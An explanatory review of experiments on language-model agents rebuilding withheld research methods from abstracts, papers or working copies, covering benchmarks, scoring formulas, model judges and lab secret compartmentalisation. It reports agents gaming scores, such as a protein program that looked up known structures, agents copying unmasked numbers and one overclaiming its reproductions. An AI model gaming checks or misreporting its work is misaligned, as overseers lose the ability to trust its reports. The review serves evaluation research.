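# How well language models reconstruct withheld research methods from partial descriptions

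## What does it mean to reconstruct a withheld method, and why measure it?

Researchers and companies often publish what a new method achieves but withhold some or all of how it works. Readers have long tried to work out the missing part. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now try too, and a growing number of experiments measure how well they do.

Suppose a company sells software for designing drug-like molecules. It publishes an abstract of a few sentences and a benchmark score, the share of the software's proposed molecules that are chemically valid, but doesn't release the code or describe the training. An outsider gives an AI agent the abstract, a public collection of known molecules and half a day on a rented graphics processor, and asks for a program that scores as well. The agent is a language model that can run code and use tools over many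 steps. It writes a program, runs it, reads the error messages, changes the program and tries again, mostly without help. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) sets up a similar test around a real closed-source molecule-design tool, left unnamed because of commercial sensitivity.

The withheld method is the procedure, code or idea that the original authors used and the testers hide from the model. The partial description is what the model gets instead. For the molecule software, the withheld method is the company's network design, code and training settings, while the partial description is the abstract, the score and the collection of molecules. Reconstructing means using the partial description to recover the withheld method, or at least to produce something that does the same job. These are different achievements, so the tester's choice of which to count as success matters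 a good deal.

### What authors keep back and what they give

Authors can keep back very different amounts:

- The code. The reader has the full paper and must turn its prose into a working program.
- The parameter settings, meaning the numbers that the authors chose by hand, such as the size of each training step or the point at which training stops. A correct program with bad settings can fail completely.
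- The methods section. The reader knows the goal and the result and has to devise the procedure.
- The central idea. The reader has the problem, perhaps with some earlier literature, and has to think of the approach.
- The finding itself. The reader has only a question and some means of running experiments. Arriving at a known result that the testers have hidden goes by the name of rediscovery.

The list is ordered roughly from least missing to most, but the order is a poor guide to difficulty. Finding a single unreported setting may take weeks of trial and error, and so be harder than working out a central idea that fits in one sentence and seems obvious to anyone who knows the field.

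Partial descriptions vary as much. A model may get a title, an abstract, a statement of the problem, the reference list, the data, a hint or two, or a working copy to query. Some of these reveal more than one would expect. A reference list shows which earlier work the authors built on. The data narrow down the method's inputs and often its outputs. An abstract can contain the central idea. In another of their tests, Muthupandiyan and colleagues give agents the abstract of ProteinMPNN, a well-known tool for designing protein sequences. The second sentence of that abstract names the type of neural network, so an agent that reads it has the main design choice even without the methods section. Even a score alone shows that a solution exists and roughly how good it is.

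A working copy is an unusual description of a method because it contains the whole method in a form that nobody can read directly. In *SWE-Recreation* (2026), the agent gets a running application and no specification. It has to explore the application through the kind of interface a human would use, work out what it does, and write its own version. In *Behavioral Skill Reconstruction*, Hua, Xu and Li (2026) treat a similar situation as a security problem. They study agent "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts, constants and data that give an agent extra abilities. A provider may sell the use of a skill and keep the files hidden. The attacker sends valid requests, records the responses and builds a clone from them, without breaking in.

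Testers can also hold the task fixed and vary how much information the description gives. Each amount is called an information condition. In *The Code of Theseus*, Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) ask an agent to rebuild 29 software libraries. In one condition, the agent gets a statement of the library's intent, part of the tests, and an interface contract, which fixes how other programs will call the library. In another, it also gets the requirements and the architecture. A single score mixes what the description contributed with what the agent could have done without it, and comparing conditions begins to separate the two.

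### Functional match and method match

A rebuilt method is a functional match if it performs about as well as the original, whether or not it works the same way. It is a method match if it uses the same idea or procedure.

An agent can easily achieve a functional match without a method match, or the reverse. Suppose the company's molecule software is a neural network that has learned from a million examples to write molecules as strings of letters, one character at a time. One agent never thinks of using a network but still achieves a functional match. It writes a program that joins small chemical fragments by the ordinary rules of bonding, so nearly everything it produces is valid, and it equals the company's score. A second agent achieves a method match by guessing the network exactly, but it stops the training too soon, and half of its strings are not molecules.

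A cruder program could score better than either by copying molecules from the collection it was given. Its score would be perfect because every copied molecule would be valid, but it would be useless to a chemist looking for new molecules. A functional match is therefore always a match on a particular measure, and a tester who picks a narrow measure may credit an agent with a tool it never built.

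Method match has a different weakness: someone has to decide what counts as the same idea. Accepting any neural network as a match would be too loose, and requiring the exact number of units in each layer would be too strict. Testers often leave the decision to a model judge, a language model that grades another model's work, usually given the original paper or a checklist. Model judges are cheap and quick, but they make mistakes. To check for a functional match, testers can normally just run the program, though studies use different formulas to turn the outcome into a score.

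Which kind of match matters depends on who wants the copy. A customer who wants to stop paying the company does not care how the copy works, but a rival laboratory that hopes to improve on the method next year may care about almost nothing else. The laboratory would gladly take the second agent's badly trained network, because it could easily fix the network by training it for longer.

A model can also achieve both matches through memorisation, meaning that it succeeds because it saw the withheld method in training. Language models learn from large collections of text and code, called training data, which may include the paper and program that the testers are withholding. Tests of reconstruction are prone to this problem because testers need the true method to grade the attempt, and the methods they can get are mostly public. The usual precaution is to pick methods that appeared after the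 model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing, but outsiders can rarely check the data. Muthupandiyan and colleagues had no access to the training data of the models they tested, and acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the models had no prior knowledge of the tools.

### Who wants the answer

Scientists want to know whether papers describe their methods completely. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, does not require authors to release code. Under its checklist, which *Leveraging generative hallucination and biophysics-informed modeling for unified biomolecular sequence-structure co-design* (2026) reprints, they must instead provide some reasonable way to reproduce the results. A full description might suffice for a new architecture, while for a closed model, other researchers should still have some way to reproduce or verify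 the work. It is hard to judge by reading whether a description is complete, particularly for the authors, who know what they meant. Asking an agent to build the method from the text is a more direct check.

However, the result of this check is hard to interpret. An agent may fail because the paper is incomplete or because the agent isn't capable enough. It may also succeed with an incomplete paper by supplying the missing details from its own general knowledge. A scientist checking a paper this way wants the rebuilt method to match the original, because reaching the same score with a different method doesn't show whether the paper's description was complete.

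Developers of closed tools have the opposite interest. Muthupandiyan and colleagues give two prominent reasons why makers of biological AI tools keep the details private. One is commercial, and the other is that some tools are dual-use, meaning they could help someone do harm as well as legitimate research, so the developer may prefer to control access. Keeping the details private serves these purposes only if the tool is hard to rebuild. Rebuilding used to be hard. Muthupandiyan and colleagues note that the OpenFold project needed dozens of academics to retrain AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, from scratch. If an agent can do comparable work from a public abstract, withholding the code protects much less than the developer supposes.

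For these developers, a functional match is enough to cause the full loss, even if the method itself stays secret. Customers can leave, or someone the developer would have refused can get the capability. Hua and colleagues make this point about skills. Existing defences aim to stop the hidden files from leaking, but a user who recovers what the files do doesn't need them.

AI laboratories have a more complicated problem, because much of what they want to protect is know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. It cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and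 2023. Some insights, such as a prompt format or a tuning trick, may take only a few sentences to pass on.

The RAND report sorts insights partly by observability, or how far outsiders can infer an insight from the system's behaviour and other external signals. Published benchmark results, outputs and response times may partly reveal a new model's architecture, and rivals easily noticed and copied the idea of models that reason at length before they answer. A subtle training trick, however, may leave no visible trace. The report describes observability only qualitatively, and a reconstruction test is one way to measure it.

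The report's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means splitting secrets so that few people hold a complete set. An appendix follows an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, whose team chooses training data. Another team has a secret recipe for training models with much less computing power, and Dr. Chen needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data. In a company without compartments, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a shared chat channel. In a company with formal compartments, someone cleared for the recipe writes a sanitised summary of how efficiency varies with the data, leaving out the techniques and configurations. An attacker who takes over Dr. Chen's systems then gets the summary but not the recipe.

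The recipe is the withheld method, and the summary is a partial description of it. The protection holds only if nobody can reconstruct the recipe from the summary. That assumption seems safe for a burglar with a stolen laptop, but less obviously safe for a strong language model that knows the published literature on training and can test its guesses.

The same worry applies to a laboratory's own AI systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal tools such as coding assistants, which often have broad access to a company's code, might reveal compartmented information to staff without clearance. One response is to limit what each research agent may see, which is easier with software than with people. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) points out that human institutions depend on training, monitoring and sanctions to keep staff within bounds, whereas an agent cannot open a document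 unless the code grants it access. But an agent needs some information to be useful, and that information may be enough for it to infer the rest.

Mosaic inference means piecing together a secret from fragments that each look harmless. The idea comes from intelligence work. According to Just Security, a site on law and national security, its most familiar use is to justify classifying documents and refusing requests under the US Freedom of Information Act.

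*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language-model agents, using an invented grocery company, Lee's Market, as an example. An agent that can read the company's private files also searches the public web, and an adversary sees only the web searches. Two searches concern the growth of Lee's Market's online traffic in 2020, and the next, on a different topic, contains the figure 15%. No single search reveals much, but the adversary can combine all three to infer the private fact that traffic grew by 15%. This secret is a single number, whereas a training recipe has many parts that must fit together, so success in inferring such a number is weak evidence that someone could reconstruct a recipe.

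Gurung and colleagues also distinguish an adversary that answers a specific question about the company from one that produces the private fact unprompted. They think the first case slightly overestimates leakage, because the question points the adversary towards connections it might otherwise have missed. The same caution applies to methods, since an agent told to look for a cheaper training recipe already has one of the fragments.

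Lawyers have argued over the mosaic theory for decades with little evidence. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls the theory uncontroversial as a fact about the world but observes that people usually offer it as an argument. David Pozen, in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), accepts the theory as "essentially valid" but complains that its applications have been "unfalsifiable". An official asserts that a seemingly unimportant document would complete an enemy's picture, and a court has little means of checking.

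A laboratory with a language model can find out more than the court could. It can give the model the fragments that one team's agent would see, ask for the recipe, and compare the answer with the real one. It should also run a no-fragment control, in which the model gets only the goal. If the model produces the recipe anyway, stricter compartments would not have kept it secret.

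## How is a reconstruction scored?

Most tests score a reconstruction in one of four ways: the share of a performance gap that the rebuilt method closes, agreement with a number reported in the original paper, points on a rubric, or a yes-or-no verdict on whether the idea is the same. Rubrics and verdicts usually need a model as the judge.

### Gap recovered

Suppose the record time for training a small language model stands at 10 minutes, and a new trick lowers it to 8. Testers hide the trick, hand an agent the 10-minute program and ask for a faster one. The agent gets the time down to 8.5 minutes. It has closed 1.5 minutes of a 2-minute gap, or 75%. The general formula is:

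gap recovered = (model's score − starting score) / (original's score − starting score)

In this example, the score is (8.5 − 10) / (8 − 10) = 0.75. An agent that changes nothing gets 0, one that matches the original gets 1, one that beats it gets more than 1, and one that makes the program slower gets a negative score. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to a real contest of this kind. Other tests use the score of a simple baseline method as the starting point.

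Some studies don't subtract a starting score. Muthupandiyan and colleagues report "reproduction fidelity", which is the rebuilt tool's score as a percentage of the original's. A weak attempt can score high on this measure. The closed molecule-design tool in their test produces valid molecules 97.5% of the time. A crude program that did so 90% of the time would have a fidelity of 92%, even though an agent might write such a program without any description of the tool. If the crude program's score were the starting score, its gap recovered would be zero. The problem is smaller for ProteinMPNN, the protein-sequence tool. The original picks the natural amino acid at 50.9% of positions and random guessing does so at about 5%, so random guessing would have a fidelity of only about 10%.

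Gap recovered depends on the starting score, which the tester chooses, and a weak starting score makes every attempt look better. It is also noisy when the gap is small. If the trick had lowered the record only from 10 minutes to 9.9, a timing error of three seconds would move the agent's score by 50 percentage points, and an average over many records would give that score as much weight as any other.

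Both formulas measure only how closely a reconstruction matches the original's performance on the chosen measure. One of Muthupandiyan and colleagues' tasks was to train a program that generates new protein structures, as the tool RFdiffusion3 does. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 100% fidelity with a program that looked up known proteins instead. The testers noticed because they had also compared the program's structures with a public database and found that 86% to 98% were nearly identical to entries in it. For the molecule tool, they checked for repetition and copying by counting how many molecules were distinct and how many were absent from the training collection.

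### Agreement with a reported number

Many papers end in a measurement, so a reconstruction has no performance score to match. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) has 111 tasks built from 20 astrophysics papers. The agent gets the data and the paper with its key numbers masked, and has to redo the analysis. One easy task is to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four criteria; the answer is 864,268. A harder one is to find the positions of three peaks in the mass distribution of merging black holes and give a range for each (nine numbers in all).

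A number counts as correct if it falls within a tolerance that the paper's authors chose, and the agent passes a task only if every number is correct. The tolerance is needed because two correct programs can give slightly different results, for instance when they draw different random samples. Sound reconstructions fail if the tolerance is too narrow, and lucky guesses and wrong methods pass if it is too wide.

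An agent can also get the right number without doing the calculation. Ye and colleagues estimated how often guessing works by having models answer without running code. About 2% to 8% of the guesses were right, depending on the model. In another check, they left the numbers unmasked, and some agents copied them, often after several failed attempts at the real calculation, and scored 15–20% higher, or more. The guessing check is easy to run, and a score of 10% on such a test would be hard to interpret without it.

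### Rubric points

A rubric divides the method into parts and awards points for each, so a partly correct attempt can earn partial credit. In *RECLAIM* (2026), agents try to reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, and a model judge grades each run from 0 to 10. The judge traces every number the agent reports to the computation that produced it. If the agent copied a number from the paper, the whole run scores zero, whereas a check that only tested whether the number was close enough to the published one would have passed it.

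The weak point of a rubric is that the total score can hide which parts of the method are missing. Suppose a rubric gives two points each for loading the data, building the network, training it, evaluating it, and using the unusual training objective that makes the method work. An agent that writes a competent standard program gets 8 out of 10 but misses the training objective, which is the only part worth withholding. A reader would need to see the separate marks to notice the omission.

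### A verdict on the idea

*Reconstruction* (Chen, Fei and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the earlier literature that a hidden paper cites and asks for five guesses at the paper's idea. A model judge compares each guess with the hidden paper's title and abstract and decides whether the core idea is the same. Sharing a topic is not enough. For example, one hidden paper tracked how a magnon condensate, a large group of magnetic waves in a single quantum state, acquires a common phase. A model proposed overlapping two such condensates and looking for interference between them, and every judge rejected the guess.

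This kind of score directly measures whether the model's idea matches the withheld method, but it doesn't test whether the model could turn that idea into a working method. A yes-or-no verdict also gives a near miss, such as the magnon proposal, the same score as a guess from the wrong field, although the near miss might be far more useful to a rival.

The match rate in this test is the share of individual guesses that match. It is easy to confuse with the chance that at least one of several guesses matches, which can be much higher. The best single model averaged a match rate of 13.3%. If its five guesses for each paper were independent, the chance that all five missed would be 0.867^5, or about 49%, so at least one would match for about 51% of papers.

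Guesses about one paper are not independent, however. Some papers have an obvious idea that several guesses will hit, while others have one that no guess will. Chen and colleagues also tested a system in which four models review and rank one another's guesses:

| | Guesses that match | Papers with at least one match |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model in each field | 14.6% | 55.1% |
| Four models together | 35.6% | 57.1% |

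With the group, the share of guesses that matched more than doubled, but the share of papers with a match barely changed. The group mostly added matches for papers where a single model already had one. If each guess had independently had a 35.6% chance of matching, about 89% of papers would have had a match, or about 80% after accounting for each judge skipping its own model's guesses. The single model's 55.1% is close to what independence predicts, perhaps because it had to offer five distinct ideas, so one match made a second less likely.

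Which figure matters depends on how long it takes to check a guess. The chance that at least one of five ideas is right is the better guide for a rival that can try them all in a week, while the per-guess rate is better if each trial takes a year. The same issue arises with repeated runs. In Ye and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 22% on average, but 39% when the best of several attempts counted. Muthupandiyan and colleagues emphasise the best of three attempts, arguing that a real copier would keep the best one. That is reasonable where the copier can measure performance, as with molecules, but someone with five guesses at a secret idea can't tell which is right without trying them.

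### How reliable are model judges?

Human graders are an imperfect standard for a model judge. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports, with five experts judging each pair. The model judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. With just 50 human judgements, the 68% could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. The judge seems to be about as good as another expert, but the experts themselves often disagreed.

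Judges do better when they have the right answer to check against. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in real papers and used two panels of three models to judge reviews. One panel used a key to decide whether a review had caught a planted error. The other had no key and decided whether the complaints in reviews of copies without planted errors were justified. Its members agreed far less, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.58. Reconstruction tests are more like the first panel's task, because the judge normally has the original method or at least its abstract.

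Model judges also agree more with people when the questions are narrow. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) measures this agreement by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. F1 was 0.72 to 0.76 on yes-or-no items and fell by about 0.2 when the judge could also award partial credit. *RECLAIM*'s judge reached 0.82 against human graders on whether each of 396 runs had reproduced the claim.

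A judge tested on human writing may do less well on model writing, which is almost everything it reads in a reconstruction test. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, found that agreement on whether the result was correct fell from a correlation of 0.76 on human-written solutions to 0.62 on model-written ones.

Research reviewed in *Beyond fabrication* (2026) found that the order in which judges see candidates can affect their judgements, and that judges can recognise and prefer their own output. Chen and colleagues never let a model judge its own guesses, but their judges differed in strictness. The Claude and GPT models accepted matches more readily than Kimi and GLM, two Chinese models. The four-model system's guesses were also about twice as long as a single model's (114 words against 56), which may have made a match easier to find. Chen and colleagues have not yet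 compared their judges' decisions with people's, so their match rates are more useful for ranking systems than as absolute figures.

Regrading with a second judge gives some idea of how much a judge's errors affect the scores. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) used a different model to regrade 207 runs. The second model gave the same score in 79% of them and was slightly more lenient overall. The best and worst agents ranked the same under both judges, but the order in the middle was uncertain. Both judges relied on the same automated analysis of the agent's code, so a mistake in that analysis would have affected both scores.

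Judges can also find a fault and then fail to lower the score for it. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes a model auditor that, in 17 of 23 cases, rounded its overall score up just enough to pass. The paper's remedy is to have the model list the faults and a fixed rule compute the verdict.

### Measuring how far a text narrows the guesses

All of these scores grade attempts one at a time. *Quantifying the Reproducibility of Astrophysical Methods with Large Language Models* (Lin and Sie, 2026) instead collects many attempts at the same method and measures how widely they spread. The more a description leaves unspecified, the more a model's reconstructions should vary across repeated attempts.

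Lin and Sie give a model a paper's title alone, the title and abstract, or the title, abstract and methods section. In each condition they prompt it 200 times for the algorithm, using a setting that makes its answers vary. They then group the answers in two ways. The lexical grouping looks for 57 technical terms, such as "random forest" or "copula", and puts together answers that use similar terms, so it tracks which components the answers include. The semantic grouping is meant to capture how the steps fit together. It uses another model to turn each answer into a list of 768 numbers, and puts together answers with similar lists.

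The spread across clusters is the Shannon entropy, measured in bits:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in cluster k. Take eight answers instead of 200. If they fall evenly into four clusters, the entropy is 2 bits. If they fall evenly into two, it is 1 bit. If seven are in one cluster and one in another, it is 0.54 bits, and if all eight are together it is zero. Information gain is the fall in entropy when the model gets more text. An abstract that takes the eight answers from four even clusters to two has supplied 1 bit.

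Low entropy only means that the answers agree, and they may agree on the wrong method. Suppose the true method belongs to the cluster with a single answer, and the other seven answers all propose something else. The entropy is still 0.54 bits. Lin and Sie therefore add a second measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the spread of answers, P, with a distribution Q that puts everything in the true method's cluster:

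JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

M is the average of P and Q, and D(P‖M) is the sum of pₖ log₂(pₖ/mₖ) over the clusters. The divergence is 0 if every answer is in the right cluster and 1 if none is. With the 7–1 split, it is 0.07 if the seven answers are right and 0.72 if only the one answer is right.

The residual is Lin and Sie's term for the divergence that remains after the model has read the full methods section. They link it to tacit knowledge, the know-how that practitioners use but papers leave unstated, though it also includes details that a paper's authors forgot to mention. The residual measures how far reconstructions are from matching the original method, so reconstructions with a large residual may still work.

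### The spectral reconstruction case

Lin and Sie tried this on a method from Lin's own research. Astronomers often know the brightness of the icy bodies beyond Neptune through only a few coloured filters, and the method estimates the full spectrum from those few measurements. Many spectra would fit them, so the method has to build in what real spectra look like. It works in four steps:

1. Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses each known spectrum into about nine numbers.
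2. Kernel density estimation (KDE) maps which combinations of those numbers are plausible, and supplies artificial spectra for training.
3. A machine-learning model learns to predict the nine numbers from the filter measurements.
4. A Gaussian copula, a way of drawing several numbers at once while keeping their correlations, produces a family of possible spectra, from which the error bars come.

The method was unpublished when the experiments ran, and its code was not public, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation for any success.

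Two fairly small open models, GPT-oss-20b and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, supplied the 200 answers per condition. The lexical results, in bits, were:

| Text given | Entropy, GPT-oss | Entropy, DeepSeek | Divergence from true method, GPT-oss | Divergence from true method, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 3.54 | 3.65 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Title and abstract | 3.52 | 3.03 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
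| Title, abstract and methods | 3.06 | 2.62 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

The abstract helped DeepSeek more than the methods section did. It reduced entropy by 0.62 bits, compared with 0.41 for the methods section, and divergence by 0.32, compared with 0.20. The abstract barely changed the entropy of GPT-oss's answers, but it moved them noticeably closer to the true method, an improvement that entropy alone would not show.

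In the semantic sorting, GPT-oss's entropy stayed at 2.0 bits throughout. DeepSeek's fell from 1.76 to 1.40 bits when the abstract was added, then fell no further. Lin and Sie call this persistent spread an "entropy floor". They suggest that more text doesn't necessarily make the answers converge, because many different programs can follow the same description of a method.

The lexical figures are inconsistent if they all come from the one 15-cluster sorting that Lin and Sie describe. A divergence of 0.16 would require about 70% of DeepSeek's answers to be in the true cluster, which would limit the entropy to about 2 bits, but the reported value is 2.62. The direction of change is therefore more trustworthy than the exact values. Entropy also depends on how much randomness the tester allows, so it can fall without any change in the text.

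Lin and Sie acknowledge that the floor may partly reflect insensitive measures. When they told models to use the copula and generated another 200 programs, the semantic measures hardly changed, even though some of the models had followed the instruction. Style also seems to affect the measures. With the full text, semantic distance from the true method was 0.32 for GPT and 0.34 for Claude, against 0.18 for the much smaller DeepSeek. Gemini came closest, at 0.13, but an earlier Gemini model had drafted the reference description from the original code, and the original author had then checked that draft.

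A second experiment tested whether the reconstructions worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet each wrote a plan and then a program. Lin and Sie ran the programs on real observations, debugging where necessary, and graded the results from 0 (invalid) to 3 (scientifically calibrated). All three models got the same grade in each condition.

With the title alone, the models chose generic statistical methods and scored 0. With the abstract, all three identified PCA but paired it with a simple regression and left out the KDE step. Their average spectra were partly right, but nothing prevented physically impossible results such as negative light, so they scored 1. With the methods section, they combined PCA, KDE and a machine-learning model, and their average spectra passed, but they scored 2 because their error bars were too narrow and often missed the true spectrum. Most of the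 programs had drawn the nine numbers independently, ignoring the correlations that the copula preserves.

The third attempt is close to a functional match for someone who wants only a best estimate of the spectrum, but it would mislead an astronomer who needs to know how far to trust that estimate. The manuscript had never mentioned the copula, and because of this result its authors added a description before publication.

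It is one method, though, and Lin helped invent it, describe it and grade the reconstructions. Lin and Sie argue that when several different models leave out the same step, the text is probably at fault, and in this case the text was incomplete. But models with similar training can miss the same things, and Lin and Sie observe that the three large models wrote in a common style unlike the human original. A specialist reading the same text might have added the copula without being told to. The incomplete text also can't explain why some models largely ignored the copula in the follow-up, when the prompt explicitly asked for it.

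## How well do agents rebuild a method from the full paper without its code?

People can often rebuild a method from its published paper, which is usually the fullest description outsiders get. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports attempts to implement 255 machine-learning papers from 1984 to 2017 without looking at their authors' code. Raff succeeded with 162 of them (63.5%).

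A reproduction succeeded if Raff's own code confirmed at least three quarters of the paper's claims. The improvement could be smaller than the paper reported, so a claimed 700-fold speed-up counted as confirmed even if Raff's version managed only 300-fold. As a last resort, Raff accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones.

The figure may slightly overstate human ability. Raff chose papers out of personal interest and excluded any whose code he saw before he had reproduced the paper. People are most likely to look at the code when they are stuck, so this rule may have removed some failures from the count. Raff also had no fixed deadline, and he left out papers from 2018 onwards because slow reproductions would have looked like failed ones.

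Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which were related to success. Readability had the strongest relationship, which Raff measured by the number of readings it took to get a nearly complete program. Success was also related to whether the paper stated its parameter settings and whether the authors answered emailed questions, but the year of publication made no detectable difference. Agents usually can't ask the authors, who can sometimes fill a gap in a paper with one sentence.

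### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, partly makes up for this by giving the agent clarifications from each paper's authors. It covers 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The agent must write a program that reproduces the paper's results. It may browse the internet but may not consult the authors' code or anyone else's replication. A model judge marks the attempt against a rubric that the testers developed with the authors. The rubrics contain 8,316 items in total.

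When the test came out in April 2025, the best agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, reports that OpenAI's o1 came second with 13.2% and that the agents could write multi-step plans but couldn't carry them out. Doctoral researchers who tried three of the papers scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts.

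These scores are the share of rubric marks an agent earned. An agent can earn marks without reproducing a paper's main result, so the 21% can't be compared with Raff's 63.5%.

Agents have since scored higher than the researchers, but the evidence is limited. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on three randomly chosen papers from the 20. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about 60%. The researchers' score also came from three papers, but probably not the same three. Each model had only two runs per paper in each setting, and the averages leave out runs that produced no valid submission. Still, 60% is nearly three times the best agent score from April 2025, and the random choice of papers is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

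Salle and colleagues mainly studied how agents cope when hours of work produce more text than their model can take in at once. Near the limit, the software around the model prompts it to summarize the work so far, then replaces the full record with the summary. An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored about 60% when this happened late and 38% when it happened early and often. GPT-5.4 wasn't sensitive to the timing, but its score dropped from 59% to 43% when the software deleted its earlier reasoning before each summary. A low score on a long reconstruction may therefore partly reflect information the agent lost along the way, and doesn't necessarily mean that the model couldn't understand the method.

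Scores for later models are hard to find. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists five tests of whether a model could help to improve AI systems, including finding bugs in OpenAI's own research experiments and speeding up the training of a small language model. *PaperBench* is not one of the five, and none of them involves rebuilding a published method from its description.

### One number per paper

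*RECLAIM*, from September 2026, sets a stricter standard. For each of 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, the testers chose in advance a single result that the agent must reach. They took it from the experiment that needs the fewest resources while still supporting the paper's central claim. For the paper on SharpZO, a technique for adapting models that link images and text, the target is 79.42% accuracy on a standard set of satellite images. The agent gets the paper, any materials the authors released and the target. It has to work out which configuration produced that number, run the experiment and get a result within a stated tolerance of it.

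A run counts as a reproduction if the model judge gives it at least 8 points out of 10. The testers sorted the papers into three tiers by what their authors had released:

| What the authors released | Papers | Reproduced by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Best rate of any agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 14 | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 9 | 27% |
| Data, but no code | 33 | 4 | 15% |

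Without the weights, which are the numbers a network learns in training, the agent has to train the model again. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best rate in the first two tiers. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 had the best rate without code, at 5 papers out of 33. With so few papers, that result is consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 31%.

Each tier contains different papers, which makes the tiers harder to compare. Authors who release no code might also write less complete descriptions or work on harder problems. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the drop from 41% to 12% is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the drop from 41% to 27% could be. Three of the four agents averaged slightly higher marks on papers without weights than on papers with everything released.

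The four agents made 132 attempts to reproduce papers without code, and 13 succeeded. In 38 of the others, the agent wrote the method but never checked any part of it against the numbers in the paper. In another 24 it ran the wrong experiment, and in ten it never ran one. Omitted details may also have contributed, but many of these failures look like the result of poor working habits.

The agents also stopped early. Each paper came with a budget of time on H100s, a type of Nvidia processor, and failed attempts used an average of 29% of it. On the papers with the largest budget, 96 hours, agents used 6.2% of the time and reproduced one result in 48 attempts. More computing power would not have helped agents that left most of their budget unused. The runs that succeeded in rebuilding a method were more careful, comparing each component with a figure in the paper before using much computing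 time on it.

In 76 of the failed runs across all three tiers, the agent carried out a faithful version of the experiment but missed the target number. Nobody reproduced the same papers by hand on the same machines, so *RECLAIM* can't separate an agent's mistakes from differences in hardware or random seeds. Of the 33 papers without weights, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fully reproduced nine and partially reproduced another 13. Many of those partial results would probably still be useful to a rival who wanted the method.

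An agent's own report is a poor guide to whether it succeeded. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 reproductions, but the judge found 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported its successes, claiming 19 reproductions when the judge found 27.

The 15% figure may not be the limit of what agents can do, mainly because the testers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. They tested Muse Spark 1.2 and three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7. Each agent had one attempt per paper. The tests cost $4,835 in total, or about $12 per run and $66 per confirmed reproduction, so someone trying to copy a method could afford many more attempts or a more expensive model.

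### Why agents did better on four scientific papers

A stronger model with more help did far better on a different set of papers. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.4, four papers that apply machine learning to physical systems. Two are about physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy a known equation as well as fit data. Another presents SINDy, a method that picks out, from many candidate terms, the few that describe how a system changes over time. The fourth, which Bilionis co-wrote, estimates physical quantities and their uncertainty.

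The agent had the text of each paper and any data the paper provided or referred to, but was not allowed to use the authors' code. Three independent runs on each paper took between 1.2 and 13 hours. In every run, the agent listed the results it had to reproduce, and by the end it had marked all 158 as matched.

The agent chose the targets and wrote the rules for accepting them, which makes its perfect score less impressive. It had to write each rule before judging the result, so it was not supposed to relax a rule after a failure. But the rules varied from run to run. For one of the neural-network papers, the three runs used the same type of rule on only 5 of 11 claims. One run might require a number to match, while another accepted a similar overall pattern. The number of targets also varied, with two runs on the fourth paper listing eight and the other listing 25.

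Hans and Bilionis therefore made a separate check on 13 numerical claims, using thresholds they based on the accuracy reported in the original papers. Three runs per claim gave 39 values, and 37 fell within their thresholds. The two misses had errors of 4.8%, against a limit of 1%, and 16.4%, against a limit of 10%. The agent had counted both as matched.

A value could pass this check and still vary a lot between runs. One of the neural-network methods estimates the coefficients of an equation from data. For one coefficient, the three runs had errors of 7.3%, 0.14% and 0.014%, all within the 10% limit. The paper doesn't give the random seeds or the sampled data points, so nobody could repeat the exact calculation from the text.

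Several differences between the tasks could explain the gap between 37 out of 39 here and 5 out of 33 for the best agent on *RECLAIM*'s papers without code. A few equations can describe much of a physics-informed network or of SINDy, and an agent can often generate the data by simulating the system. All the runs on two of the papers finished on a laptop. Three of the papers also date from 2016 and 2017, so GPT-5.4's training data could easily have included descriptions and implementations of their methods.

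The targets were also looser. Many slightly different programs can reach an error below 1%, whereas *RECLAIM* requires a particular published value.

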